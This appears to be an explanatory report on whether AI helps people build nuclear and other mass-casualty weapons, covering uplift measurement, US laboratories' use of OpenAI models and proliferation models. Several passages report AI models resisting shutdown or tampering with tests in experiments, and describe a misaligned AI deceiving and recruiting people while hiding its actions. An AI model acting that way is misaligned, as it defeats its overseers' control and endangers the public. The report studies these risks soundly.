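# AI Assistance in Nuclear and Other Weapons Development, and the Risk of Manipulated Human Intermediaries

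## What are the two routes, and who would take them?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can kill very large numbers of people. Most people have been unable to obtain them because expertise is scarce, governments guard the most dangerous materials, and big projects are hard to hide. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence weakens those obstacles. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models answer technical questions and write software. Some also work as AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision.

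AI could contribute to a catastrophic attack by two routes. The first is technical help, where someone who wants a weapon asks a model for explanations or troubleshooting and gets further than they would have alone. The second is directing people, where an AI system, acting on someone's behalf or on its own, steers people into doing part of the work. They may not know what the work is for.

Researchers often study the two routes separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses help with biological and chemical weapons under misuse, but lists deception and persuasion among the abilities that could let an AI system escape human control. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts both weapons development and manipulation in a single category,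 "dangerous capabilities". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an association of AI developers, also discusses help with planning an attack alongside the manipulation of staff at nuclear sites.

The two routes overlap when a plan requires physical work that the planner cannot do alone. Software cannot carry a box or walk through a door, and AI agents already ask people for help in ordinary work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes systems that ask a person to supply missing information, approve a step or handle a physical object, although it found no general protocol by which agents recruit, pay and check human workers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people, as some online marketplaces now allow, gains every physical ability those people have. Human plotters can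 also lack helpers, and could use AI to find them. But a plotter who gets good enough technical help from AI may need fewer human colleagues.

### The possible authors

The Federation of American Scientists is a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs. Its paper *Converging Risks* (2026) treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, which is a useful rule of thumb. The same AI model increases the threat from some users more than from others, because extra capability changes little where capability is already high and nothing where nobody means harm.

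Nine states have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. They already have the designs, material and specialists, so AI mainly makes work they would do anyway faster and cheaper.

A state without nuclear weapons could gain more. It has territory, money and legal authority over its own industry, but it may lack experienced people. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff who design a bomb and keep the project hidden. In its worst case, frontier systems rival entire design teams within a few years. This forecast covers only expertise, which is part of what such a state would need.

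A terrorist group usually has intent but little else. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people, is a famous exception. A lone attacker has even less, with no one to share the tasks, though also no accomplice who might talk to the police. A patient and knowledgeable adviser could in principle supply expertise that both lack.

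The last candidate is an AI system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, and they disagree about whether such a system belongs on a list of possible attackers. The argument for including it is that systems with very different final aims might all take similar intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown, because those steps help with almost any aim. The Federation of American Scientists and others call these steps convergent instrumental goals. In controlled experiments, some models have resisted shutdown or tampered with test conditions. Critics reply that the experimenters often built artificial settings and told the model to pursue a goal, and that a model's ability to behave this way under pressure is weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

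Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied with two colleagues whether AI could exterminate humanity. He described their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They concluded that an AI system would have to acquire that objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed. They judged this immensely hard, but not impossible. An attack that killed many people without ending the species would be easier, because the system would not have to survive without humans. It would still need control over physical things and, if it had no body, human help.

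Real cases may not fit one heading. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states may hide their involvement by working through private contractors, volunteer networks and other proxies, as they have long done in cyber operations. It adds that private groups may benefit from tools that states developed. The expert survey's category of dangerous capabilities also includes system failures, which cause harm that no person or machine intended.

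### What a weapons effort needs

A weapons effort needs explicit and tacit knowledge, materials, equipment, organisation and secrecy, whoever is behind it. AI affects some of these more than others.

Knowledge here means the science and general principles that a person can read about, much of which has long been public. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as a cook's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the view that in biology, lack of skill is often a bigger barrier for an untrained person than lack of knowledge. Chatbots clearly offer knowledge. It is much less settled whether they can also teach skill, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026*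 concludes that current systems can provide some of it, for instance by helping a user work out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

Some experts doubt that better advice changes much for a novice, because a model can't supply equipment or regulated substances, and the novice must still carry out difficult procedures. This objection is strongest for nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) describe access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group. AI might still help someone reach a person who has access, but its role would then shift from giving technical help to directing people.

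Organisation means dividing the work, paying for it, keeping to a schedule and noticing when a result is wrong. AI agents already do this kind of coordinating in ordinary offices, so they might also be able to do it for a criminal. A large effort also needs many people, and each extra person may leave, boast or inform.

That makes secrecy harder as a project grows. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits past success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to the difficulty of getting material for a bomb and the visibility of the large plants involved. AI could make secrecy easier or harder. Replacing human advisers with software removes potential informers, but a company that runs the model on its own computers may notice suspicious questions.

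### Uplift, and why the baseline matters

AI's contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much using AI increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they would have had anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that measuring uplift requires comparing similar users, some with AI assistance and some with conventional sources. If a model repeats a paragraph that anyone can find with a search engine or in a university textbook, the uplift may be close to zero even if the paragraph is alarming.

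Much safety testing skips this step. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm, because it typically ends once the system produces harmful text. It doesn't test whether a person could act on the text, or what the same person could have done without it. They propose a trial with at least three arms: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The AI-only arm shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the system's answer.

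For the result they suggest a ratio. Divide performance with AI by performance without it:

*U* = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI. The ratio is easy to read but can mislead on its own, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a group must work out a viable plan and obtain a closely guarded material. Suppose also that AI helps only with the plan, and that the group's chance of obtaining the material does not depend on how it worked out the plan.

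| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a viable plan | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of obtaining the material | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of clearing both hurdles | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

AI raises the group's successes from one to five per 10,000 attempts. The uplift ratio is 5, which matches the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of an effect large enough to worry about, but the group still fails 9,995 times in 10,000. If AI raised success on a harmless task from 20% to 40%, the ratio would be only 2, but the absolute gain would be 20 percentage points, 500 times the group's gain.

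Small absolute risks can matter a great deal. If a success in the invented example killed 100,000 people, the four extra successes per 10,000 attempts would mean an average of 40 more deaths per attempt. The number of attempts can also change. Ten groups trying without AI would produce an expected 0.001 successes. If AI made the project look feasible to a thousand groups and gave each of them the better odds from the example, the expected number would be 0.5. A trial that measures how well each participant performs cannot detect an increase in how many people try.

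The ratio is hard to interpret when many participants, or none, succeed without AI. If half succeed without AI, *U* cannot rise above 2 even if AI makes everyone succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI, the formula divides by zero and *U* becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U* as a warning that AI has enabled someone to do a task they were incapable of before. That is right if the true success rate without AI is zero, but in a small trial, zero successes among 20 people is also quite compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. A single lucky participant in the AI group would then trigger the warning. Readers of any uplift result therefore need both success rates and the number of participants as well as the ratio.

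### The people in between

A human intermediary is a person who carries out part of a harmful act at the direction of someone or something else. There are four main kinds:

- A deceived intermediary does not know what the task is really for.
- A hired intermediary does the task for money.
- A persuaded intermediary has come to believe that the act is right or necessary.
- An insider has authorised access to a sensitive site, system or material and misuses it, knowingly or not.

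The kinds of intermediary overlap. Deception, payment and persuasion are reasons people act, while insiders matter because of what they can reach, so an insider may also be deceived, hired or persuaded. Threats can replace persuasion. Payment and deception often go together. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of one marketplace, found that workers could not tell whether their employer was a person or a program, and might not understand what a task was for.

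What an intermediary knows matters most for blame. In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the knowledge or capacity to be guilty of it. A courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel may be one, but the case is different if the courier suspects and takes the money anyway. Knowledge also matters for prevention, because a person who was deceived may stop on learning the truth, while one who was convinced to help may not.

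### Neighbouring subjects, and what stays unsaid

Two dangers often discussed alongside these routes fall outside the subject. One is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The other is that AI inside a nuclear command system could launch missiles by itself, or leave leaders so little time to decide that they blunder into war. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* deals with AI in command and early-warning systems, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves AI in command and control out of its work on nuclear security. The separation makes sense because these dangers come from what armed forces choose to automate, whereas the two routes, technical help and directing people, both work through human beings who build, carry, open or authorise something. The subject therefore includes an officer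 who gives an order because of a false message from an AI system.

The discussion below omits technical detail, including designs, quantities, laboratory steps, weaknesses of particular sites and methods of recruitment. This is to avoid what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls information hazards, meaning information that may do harm when shared. Researchers face the same limit. Many test AI on harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a realistic experiment might break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Some developers publish only part of their results, or none. As a result, outsiders cannot fully check some of the most important claims about how dangerous these systems are.

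## How do governments use AI in their own nuclear weapons work?

The United States already uses commercial AI models in its nuclear weapons programme, and its officials discuss this openly. Three national laboratories do most of the scientific work on American warheads: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the public evidence on how much time and money AI saves the laboratories comes from the institutions doing the work.

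### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January an agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to install its o-series models on a supercomputer called Venado. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. It gave mostly civilian or defensive examples of what the models might help with, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and spotting biological and cyber threats. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported a further aim of reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide.

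In May, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Most customers never receive the weights and instead send their questions over the internet to the company's computers, where the company can monitor them. Los Alamos has its own copy, so it can run the model on a closed system with no internet connection.

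By late August Venado had moved to the classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model there. The stated uses now included studying how plutonium ages. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said the agency was using its computing power and AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how its facilities run.

This work matters to NNSA because the United States, which carried out more than 1,000 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, has carried out none since. Scientists now use simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon any "disease" they choose and then explode it in a thousand different ways. Such simulations are much older than chatbots, but AI systems can now learn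 from the records of the old tests and help scientists use them.

Los Alamos holds millions of documents about weapons. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes an AI tool that makes classified documents searchable. Fewer and fewer people at the laboratories have taken part in a nuclear test, so a good search tool could recover a lot of what their predecessors wrote down, though not the tacit knowledge they never recorded.

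Staff quickly adopted the OpenAI model, and Grider said he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". This is weak evidence that they rely on it for weapons work, because weapons scientists also write code and draft reports. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested a possible use more directly tied to weapons. He told Vox that AI might help find ways to make parts of the arsenal cheaper and easier to manufacture, and safer for the people who handle them.

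### The Genesis Mission

President Trump turned these efforts into a national programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order joins the national laboratories with companies, universities, weapons production plants and national security sites (Federal Register, 2025). They are to use data from decades of federal research to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

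In February 2026 the department published the *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 problems for the mission to address. Most concern civilian subjects such as fusion energy, water supply and the electricity grid. Seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

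Three of the seven aim to protect people from others' weapons. In these, AI would help to detect and respond to a nuclear or radiological attack, trace radioactive material to its source, and spot signs in satellite images and other data that someone is moving such material illicitly. In the other four, which support the American arsenal, AI would help to search old nuclear data, run more experiments at research facilities, speed up safety planning and production, and improve the handoff between weapon designers and manufacturers.

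The count of seven is slightly low, because an eighth challenge, on materials for "strategic deterrence", is listed among the civilian ones. A later list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, has 33 challenges from more than 15 agencies. One challenge is "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems".

Brandon Williams, NNSA's current head, is blunter about AI's role in weapons work than Los Alamos was in January 2025. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he writes that Genesis will improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. He also wants the laboratories to devise weapons beyond those the government already plans to build, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. The difference may be partly due to audience, since Los Alamos was announcing a partnership to the general public and Williams was writing for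 readers who follow defence. Still, his plans go beyond using AI to guard and maintain existing weapons, which is all that some readers may have taken the 2025 announcements to mean.

The executive order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26. It asks the department for clearer, measurable goals, which would make it easier to judge whether Genesis works. So far, the nuclear side of the mission has one prominent quantified result, a test vehicle called Aires Tide.

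### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a flight-test vehicle, not a warhead. NNSA uses flight tests to collect data on the reliability, accuracy and performance of its weapons under realistic conditions (NNSA, 2022). The full-size version of Aires Tide is a 3D-printed cone 11 feet tall. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, it measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia built it to demonstrate a concept and does not intend to put it into production, but sees in it the possibility of designing new weapons systems far more quickly and cheaply.

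NNSA (2026) announced the project on 24 June and reported two successful flight tests in May, in which scientists dropped test vehicles from 32,000 feet over an army test range in Utah. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* reports that the team released two smaller versions of the 11-foot cone from a balloon and recovered one of them. Sandia National Laboratories describes the vehicle in the 19 May test as half-scale. The tests are evidence that the smaller vehicles flew and gathered data. They provide little evidence of how the full-size vehicle would fare in the conditions it is meant to measure, because a fall from a balloon is much gentler than a flight on a long-range missile.

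Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, told SIGNAL Media that his team had connected an AI model to the software engineers use to simulate designs. An engineer could then ask for a structure that met certain requirements. The model would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options, and people would choose among them. Normally engineers set up and check each variation by hand, which takes much of their time. The AI also worked on where to place components inside the vehicle.

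NNSA's headline is that this approach produced the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Both figures need some care.

Sandia National Laboratories says the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and usually takes about two years. By those figures, the project was nearly five times faster than usual (24 ÷ 5 = 4.8), less than NNSA's figure of seven. For the project to be seven times faster, the usual process would have to take 35 months. NNSA may have timed a different stage or used a different project for comparison, but it does not explain its figure.

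Sandia repeats the cost figure but makes the comparison with "traditional methods". Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratory has data from similar past work, which is better than a guess. But neither NNSA nor Sandia gives the costs behind the ratio or identifies the older vehicle. The older vehicle's identity matters because a demonstrator may not have to pass all the checks required of a vehicle for regular use. If the older vehicle had to pass them, some of the saving would come from leaving out that work.

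It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. The phrase "traditional manufacturing" suggests that much of it came from 3D printing. The team printed the cone as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days, which Sandia says significantly reduced time and cost. Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever" and cost much more. AI did not make the printer faster, although it may have produced shapes that only a printer could make economically.

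As a hypothetical example, if printing alone made the vehicle 10 times cheaper, AI would need to add only a factor of 1.5 to reach 15, because the savings multiply. If printing made it three times cheaper, AI's factor would be five. Both cases are consistent with the published ratio. To tell them apart, the laboratories would have to compare the job done with both tools, with neither, with AI only and with printing only. Vaccaro and colleagues raise the same problem about testing chatbots, where the result means little without the right comparison group.

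Aires Tide is also less of a test of Genesis than NNSA implies by calling it the platform's first tangible demonstration. Work began in October 2025, the month before Trump signed the Genesis order, and Los Alamos and Livermore already had their supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan. The order may have brought money and attention, but the laboratories could evidently start without it.

Even a fivefold gain in speed would be large for a government programme. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", presumably the o3 that OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos in May 2025. It was probably not the best available, and newer models could well do more.

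They would still be doing it for people with unusual advantages. The laboratories could check the AI's suggestions against their own simulations on two of the world's most powerful computers, and experienced engineers could reject the bad ones. Even then, one of the main difficulties Turner described was getting partners at different sites to share design files. Aires Tide is therefore evidence that AI can speed up weapons work in a well-equipped state, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for anyone else.

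### How new is this?

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, thinks the alarm about AI and nuclear weapons is overdone. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American, and computers can help with everything in weapons work. He also said that nobody in the American government proposes letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Williams makes the same distinction, welcoming AI in building weapons but saying that their use is for the president alone to decide.

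History largely supports Lin's view. In 1943 two physicists at Los Alamos, Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman, raced a team of people using desk calculators against IBM punched-card machines. According to Vox, the people kept pace for two days, then got tired and fell behind. Los Alamos scientists later used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In 1976 the laboratory installed the Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world.

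Machine learning was part of weapons work before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed a project called Vidya to bring together its research on machine learning for weapons design and stockpile decisions. Sandia National Laboratories later gave its staff a chatbot, which the laboratory's *SandiaAI chat* describes as the first of its kind in the nuclear weapons complex. The chatbot ran separately from the public ChatGPT and was for sensitive but unclassified questions. Putting o3 on a classified machine extended this use of AI.

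The weapons laboratories used to be among the customers who pushed computing forward, and companies such as IBM and Cray built machines that suited them. OpenAI, by contrast, built its models for a mass market, and the laboratories became customers later. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". A government in that position depends on a private company for a tool that its weapons scientists use every day, and has less influence over how the company makes it.

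Lin worries that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". His concern is with assessing actual or possible attacks, which several of the Genesis challenges cover. An engineer can test a bad design for a test vehicle by simulating it or dropping it from a balloon, but officials who wrongly identify the source of a nuclear attack may not get a chance to correct their mistake.

All of this evidence is American, so it doesn't show what the other eight states with nuclear weapons are doing. Those states have similar reasons to be interested in AI. Vox notes that every country except North Korea has given up live nuclear tests since the 1990s, so most of them must also find other ways to judge whether their weapons work. Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China but says it is in a "capabilities race" centred on advanced science and manufacturing.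 If the Russian and Chinese governments believe him, they have another reason to use AI as the United States does.

### Commercial models beside classified data

Using a company's AI model for nuclear weapons work could expose secrets. Williams says the model behind Aires Tide runs on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, and that only the US government can see its output. The government also licensed it with guardrails adapted to national security work. That makes sense because the protections on a public model could interfere with weapons scientists' work. One such protection is the classifier that NNSA helped the AI company Anthropic build to flag dangerous nuclear questions.

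An air gap guards against the simplest kind of leak, in which a scientist's secret question ends up on a company's servers. But in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jacob Wentz points out that laboratories and companies often train models and share files on less restricted systems. An intruder looking for commercial secrets there might also learn something about nuclear work. Wentz adds that even air-gapped networks are not immune to attack.

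Wentz also worries that a theft could turn into a crisis. If a foreign intelligence service broke into a shared system to steal an AI company's model weights, American officials might mistake this for an attempt to scout out nuclear systems and retaliate far more harshly than they would over ordinary industrial espionage. He acknowledges that this prospect could deter some thieves, but it would make any break-in that did happen more dangerous.

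The laboratories are hard to get into, so a spy may instead target a university or company that holds some of the same data. Genesis increases the number of these targets. The Department of Energy's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners, announced in July 2026. CSIS recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins a planned platform for sharing scientific data, and keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories. It also recommends that the government treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help against state-backed hackers.

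The partnerships could also improve security. Models inside the laboratories could find faults in the stockpile before they become serious, or detect an intrusion as it happens. Wentz wants security to be part of the design from the start, because adding it after dozens of institutions have connected their systems would be much harder. He does not argue for keeping AI companies out.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, is more concerned about what researchers will discover. He told Scientific American that much of the science the department wants to accelerate is dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful applications. Research in synthetic biology, for example, might reveal a path to biological weapons. He suggests spending some of Genesis's resources on countermeasures and on cybersecurity to stop others from stealing dangerous results.

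Williams's reassurances do not address this problem because they concern classified machines. Most of the Genesis challenges are civilian science involving universities and private companies, where scientists normally expect to publish. Tighter security would help with results that everyone already recognises as dangerous. For other dangerous results, someone would have to notice the danger before the work left the laboratory, and faster research leaves less time to do that.

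## Could AI help a newcomer build a nuclear weapon?

AI is useful to American weapons scientists partly because they have old test records, experienced colleagues and nuclear material. A government or group starting from nothing has none of these. Many nuclear specialists doubt that AI would enable a newcomer to build a bomb, mainly because the material is hard to get.

### The argument from material

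The basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and all nine nuclear-armed states developed their weapons without chatbots. The most recent, North Korea, held its first test in 2006. Much of the physics has been in libraries for decades, and a student half a century ago could already find a good deal of what a chatbot might explain today. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the result, according to CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?*. Nobody built the bomb, so it is unknown whether the design would have worked.

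Phillips lacked weapons-usable nuclear material, meaning uranium or plutonium that could be used in a nuclear explosive. A state can produce it in large industrial plants, but anyone else would have to steal it or be given it. Governments guard it behind several independent layers of security, so that one failure does not let an intruder through, and they protect the most dangerous material most strictly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also monitors civilian nuclear sites in states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its inspectors visit, seal equipment, install cameras and check operating records.

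Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation researcher in Washington, thinks AI will not help states build nuclear weapons that they could not have built without it. In Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), he argues that AI cannot "magic up" the nuclear material, and that there is no evidence that language models can pass on the tacit knowledge needed to turn it into a weapon.

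This view has some historical support. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery concludes that A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, which should have made nuclear weapons spread much faster, slowed their spread overall. Khan, who worked on Pakistan's bomb, stole nuclear plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. Libya and Iran also lacked the trained people and industry to use what they bought. Because the customers bought similar equipment, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for and eventually shut the network down. North Korea did better than the others, but its first test did not depend on Khan's technology.

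The comparison with AI is limited because someone can ask a language model why a part failed, which Khan's customers could not do with a drawing. Its answer might be wrong, especially in a field where so much is secret, but even a partly reliable adviser would offer something that Khan's network did not.

### Small groups and the 2025 workshops

A small group cannot build and run the plants that produce nuclear material, so it would have to obtain existing material. Lackner and Kara think a group that had the material might be able to make a crude device using public information. If they are right, AI's technical explanations add little for such a group, and preventing it from building a weapon depends almost entirely on keeping the material away from it.

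The Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops on this problem in 2025 with AI developers and nuclear security specialists. The Forum's summary, published in January 2026, describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats that is unlikely to create entirely new ones. The specialists worried most about theft of nuclear material and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation from a nuclear facility. They thought AI might help an attacker combine scattered public information, plan an attack, or deceive staff.

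Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's account, report that participants expected AI to help mainly before an attack. At the best-protected sites, someone would probably still have to get inside. Some participants doubted that the latest models add much even to the preparation, since older software could also search large amounts of data. Nobody at the workshops measured how much AI would help, so the participants' conclusions are informed opinion. The Forum, which represents AI companies, paid for the series.

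The organisers also left out weapon design and concentrated on theft and sabotage, partly because progress on design would have required classified information. "Accelerant" is therefore a judgement about attacks on civilian sites, and it provides little evidence about whether AI could help a state's engineers design a warhead.

Secrecy makes that second question very hard for outsiders to test. Testers need correct answers to compare with a model's, and governments keep many of those answers secret, so an outsider may be unable to tell a dangerous reply from a confident mistake. Someone with a security clearance could tell, but may not be free to publish the result. Anthropic says the sensitivity of this information makes it hard for a private company to evaluate nuclear risks alone, and NNSA now assesses its models.

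The Forum also raises a problem that clearances would not solve. Planning a break-in at a nuclear site is much like planning one at any other guarded site, so there may be little specifically nuclear knowledge to test. The Forum suggests that testing the defences of nuclear facilities may be more useful than testing AI models, but it also hopes to develop tests that don't require secret information. Without such tests, a lack of alarming public results is weak evidence that the models are safe.

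The case for worrying about small groups is that they face a security system run by people, which can fail, whereas a state needs a whole industry. AI could supply some of the planning skill they lack. Open-weight models make the problem harder because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw a model once it is released. Lackner and Kara therefore expect most of the burden to fall on those who run and regulate nuclear sites. These organisations cannot assume that a chatbot will refuse to help an attacker, but they can reconsider how much they publish and prepare for better-informed attackers.

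This falls well short of showing that AI would make a terrorist bomb likely, because terrorists with a better plan would still have to get past armed guards.

### What a state could gain

A state can build its own plants to make the fissile material, but it needs time, money and secrecy. AI might help a little with each.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Department of Defense, surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The respondents generally saw AI as an accelerator, "not an equaliser". Most agreed that it could help with simulation if it had good data, and they expected smaller gains in manufacturing. They doubted its value for the most specialised parts of the work.

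The condition about data matters greatly for a newcomer, which has no archive like the one at Los Alamos. Bajema and Zarka note that a hacker might steal such records, and that this becomes easier as laboratories digitise them.

They write that the greatest risks come from those who already have expertise and resources, but also that newcomers may gain more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the country that gains most has good engineers and a modern industry but no experience of building weapons. In Aires Tide, however, American engineers reported large savings in time and money, which fits less well with the idea that established powers gain little.

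The respondents were also judging AI models from 2025 or earlier. Bajema and Zarka stress that public models often make plausible errors that a novice cannot spot. Models have improved greatly since then, so this objection has weakened faster than the objection about material.

The political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog are more worried. They argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI differs from the technologies that disappointed earlier nuclear programmes. Companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, science and coding because customers pay for those skills. This training also produces some ability relevant to weapons, without any government having to fund it.

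Allison and Herzog also expect states to have little trouble putting AI to use. Montgomery describes many governments that acquired a technology but could not absorb it, because their organisations were badly run or their engineers had never worked with anything similar. But people everywhere already use commercial AI at work, and Allison and Herzog compare them with Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of the country's military drone operations. This comparison offers a would-be nuclear state only limited encouragement, because racing drones is much closer to flying military ones than using a chatbot is to building a warhead.

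A government could also hide a weapons program more easily if it needed fewer specialists who might talk and used new manufacturing methods to work in smaller buildings. Montgomery replies that a plant producing nuclear material gives off much the same signs no matter how its parts were made, and that orders for unusual supplies can alert investigators.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different stages. Inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because it tends to leave traces or need large buildings. Turning the material into a weapon can happen in smaller laboratories that are harder to find. AI's help with calculation and design would mostly apply to this second stage. It would matter most to a state that already had the material, or a civilian programme capable of making it, and might leave other governments less time to react.

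But few governments want to use that option. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce nuclear material and have not built weapons. Sweden, Switzerland and Japan all considered building them but went no further, largely because they had no clear reason to continue, according to Montgomery. Making the engineering easier does not create a threat that a government needs to deter, but it could change the decision of a government that already feels threatened and has held back because the project looked too difficult.

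### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between states that hide nuclear programmes and those trying to find them. It appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. They give each side a score on an abstract scale and track the gap between them:

*RAI* = *P* − *D*

*P* is the ability to hide a programme, *D* is the ability to detect one, and *RAI* stands for Relative Advantage Index. At the start, *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so detection is ahead by 30 points.

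The ability to hide then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents the limits of physical production, which better software cannot remove. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis.

The gap between the scores determines the chance that the world detects a secret programme. Detection is almost certain at the start and about as likely as not when the scores are equal. The chance never falls below 10%, because a programme can always give itself away.

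The last ingredient is the hazard, or how often states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years on average. In one version of each scenario it stays there. In another, more states try their luck once hiding has pulled far ahead of detection, and the rate can rise to four times its starting value. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, *R*, is then

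*R* = ∫₀¹⁰ (rate of attempts) × (1 − chance of detection) d*t*

and the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−*R*).

Two of the six scenarios show the range of results. Detection improves at its ordinary pace in both. In "Limited AI", the ability to hide initially doubles about every three years and overtakes detection after a little more than six years. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months and overtakes detection in just over a year.

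| Scenario | Do more states try when hiding is easy? | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | No | 0.17 | 16% |
| Limited AI | Yes | 0.17 | 16% |
| Transformative AI | No | 0.40 | 33% |
| Transformative AI | Yes | 1.44 | 76% |

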